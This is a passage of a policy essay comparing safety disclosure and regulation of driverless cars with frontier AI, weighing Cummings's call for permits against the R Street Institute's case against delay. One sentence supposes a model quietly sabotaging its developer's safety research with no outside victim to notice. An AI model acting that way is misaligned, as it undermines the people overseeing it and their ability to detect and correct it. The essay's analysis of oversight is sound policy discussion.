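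Many AI harms have this form. If a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, no patient can detect it from a single conversation. Other harms are delayed. A thief might use stolen model weights many months after the theft. Harms inside the developer are the hardest to see. OpenAI's unreleased model came to public attention after it affected another company, Hugging Face, but if a model quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research, there would be no outside victim to complain.

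AI companies often have better records of these events than the police have of a crash, because they can store every word a model writes. But outsiders need the company's permission to read these records.

Outsiders can check some claims about released models more easily than claims about cars. A researcher can put thousands of questions to a public chatbot from an office, but can't run Waymo's software through thousands of construction zones. A false or incomplete statement about a model in internal use, however, could stand for years. Voluntary disclosure is most necessary for these models because the public may have no other source of information, but it is also least reliable for them.

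### A few companies under close watch

Voluntary disclosure should work better for frontier AI than for automated vehicles because fewer companies are involved. NHTSA counted 59 vehicle developers in 2024, many of them little known, and several publishers of self-assessments had already closed their programs. Few people would notice if one more start-up published nothing. With only a handful of leading AI developers, journalists and researchers can read everything they publish and name those that publish nothing. A company that expects to be selling models in five years also has more to lose from a misleading document than one about to run out of money.

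Close scrutiny doesn't always lead a company to publish a safety document. Tesla is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, yet it is absent from the VSSA Index. xAI, which has the same chief executive, promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by a set date, and eventually published one. This is only one pair of companies, but the contrast suggests that scrutiny works better when a company has made a specific promise.

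Having few competitors helps promises of disclosure more than promises of restraint. Each company can see what the others are releasing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened commitments, citing their rivals.

### How quickly documents go out of date

Waymo restricted its freeway service in May 2026, so a description of the service written in early April would have been wrong a month later. Its cars were back on freeways by October and came off them again in November. Waymo's fleet grew by about 15% between the June and November recalls. NHTSA's guidance sets no schedule for updating a self-assessment.

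A document can also go out of date because the world changes. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has a flexible joint in the middle. Cruise said the software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct readings from its laser sensors. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings uses the crash to illustrate model drift, in which the patterns a model learned stop matching its surroundings. If a fleet moves to a city with different buses, a truthful account of how well it detects buses may no longer apply, even if nobody has changed the software.

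AI safety documents go out of date faster than those for automated vehicles. METR's October 2026 review judged the risk from Anthropic's models as of July. If a company replaced its best model every four months, a review with that three-month delay would describe the current model for only one month.

AI companies usually publish a report on a named model around the time of its release, so readers at least know which system the company tested, whereas a vehicle self-assessment needn't mention a software version. The report can still mislead if the company later gives the same model new tools or weaker safeguards. Because AI systems change so quickly, voluntary disclosure is less likely to work for them than for cars, unless companies publish again after each important change.

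### Cummings's case for permits

Cummings thinks governments should treat driverless cars as a warning about AI in general. She argues that driverless cars and language models fail in similar ways because both make statistical guesses from past data, and that removing the human driver only moves human error from driving to writing software.

Her examples are mostly crashes. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across traffic and stopped in the middle of the intersection because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The oncoming car hit the robotaxi, and passengers in both were injured. Another time, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote-operations center and caused a large traffic jam, a failure that wouldn't have shown up in a test of one car.

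Cummings concludes from these cases that companies "should not be left to police themselves". She wants agencies to set boundaries on where AI systems may operate, issue permits and hire people who understand the technology, but she opposes a ban or even a pause.

California's freeway restriction is good evidence for her, because officials had a permit they could modify and acted two days after the latest construction-zone incident. Her figures on harm are less persuasive. She links automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States, but the count includes driver-assistance systems, and she doesn't compare it with the deaths human drivers would have caused over the same distance. She also reports that self-driving cars have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes. Both could be true, since a cautious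 car might be hit from behind more often and still avoid most of the crashes that badly injure people.

Cummings's account of language models is out of date. She wrote that a language model "may give you nonsense" while a car can kill, but by 2026 AI models had broken into real organizations' computer systems. The models' growing abilities strengthen her case for oversight, though they undercut her claim that such systems can't cope when information is incomplete.

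The best objection to extending Cummings's proposal to AI is that a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent of a freeway, which the DMV could close to Waymo without stopping its city service. An AI model's ability to find security flaws helps both people repairing software and people attacking it, so an official can't simply remove the dangerous part. A permit could still limit who may use a model or which tools it can control, for example by keeping it off the live internet. Officials would need considerable expertise to set those limits well, and Cummings herself says the government lacks it.

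### The cost of waiting

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw nearly the opposite lesson in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute in 2026. Thierer, a fellow at this free-market think tank, had also helped write the 2018 defense of informal guidance. They argue that Congress made a deadly mistake when it failed to pass the SELF DRIVE and AV START bills. More than 278,000 people died in US motor vehicle crashes from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills wouldn't have prevented all of these deaths but maintain that earlier, wider use of driverless cars would have prevented many. The preventable deaths form an "invisible graveyard" because nobody can identify the people who would have been saved.

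Regulators do have a reason to be too cautious, because one that approves a dangerous car will face angry families, while one that delays a safe car probably won't. But Frazier and Thierer don't estimate how many deaths this particular delay caused, and a rough calculation suggests a far smaller number than the one they open with.

Suppose the House bill had led to 100,000 extra robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, or 5 billion miles in total. With human drivers, crashes over that distance would kill about 60 people, at the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If robotaxis cut that figure by 80%, they would save 48 lives a year. A fleet ten times as large would save 480, out of around 40,000 road deaths a year.

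Even those numbers are based on the assumption that the cars were ready and the law was holding them back. Waymo built its service with cars that had ordinary controls, so it didn't need the exemptions in the bills. Frazier and Thierer complain that only ten cities had authorized driverless cars, but by November 2026 Waymo alone was operating in 15, still without a federal law. Their argument is stronger against states and cities that kept out services with a good record elsewhere. The bills' limits on state regulation might have helped to prevent that.

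Frazier and Thierer argue that in AI, "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". Following this rule requires results that outsiders can see, including the mileage that robotaxi companies don't have to publish, so the rule supports compulsory reporting.

Judging safety by past outcomes also works much better for frequent harms than for rare ones. If an event has a constant probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so *n* trials without the event show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a robotaxi fleet's death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's 4,488 cars could do that in about 13 months if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Showing that the chance of an AI catastrophe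 is below 1% a year would take 300 years without one, and the models would have changed long before then.

Frazier and Thierer could reply that most AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophe. They count more than 1,500 pending proposals, on subjects such as biased software, pricing algorithms and chatbot speech. Their approach makes good sense for many of these, because evidence accumulates quickly, mistakes can be reversed, and a badly written rule could keep a useful product from people who need it.

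But the R Street Institute essay's first recommendation is that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, including how companies train, evaluate and launch their leading models. Real-world results are scarcest at that stage, because much of the danger arises before the public has used the model.
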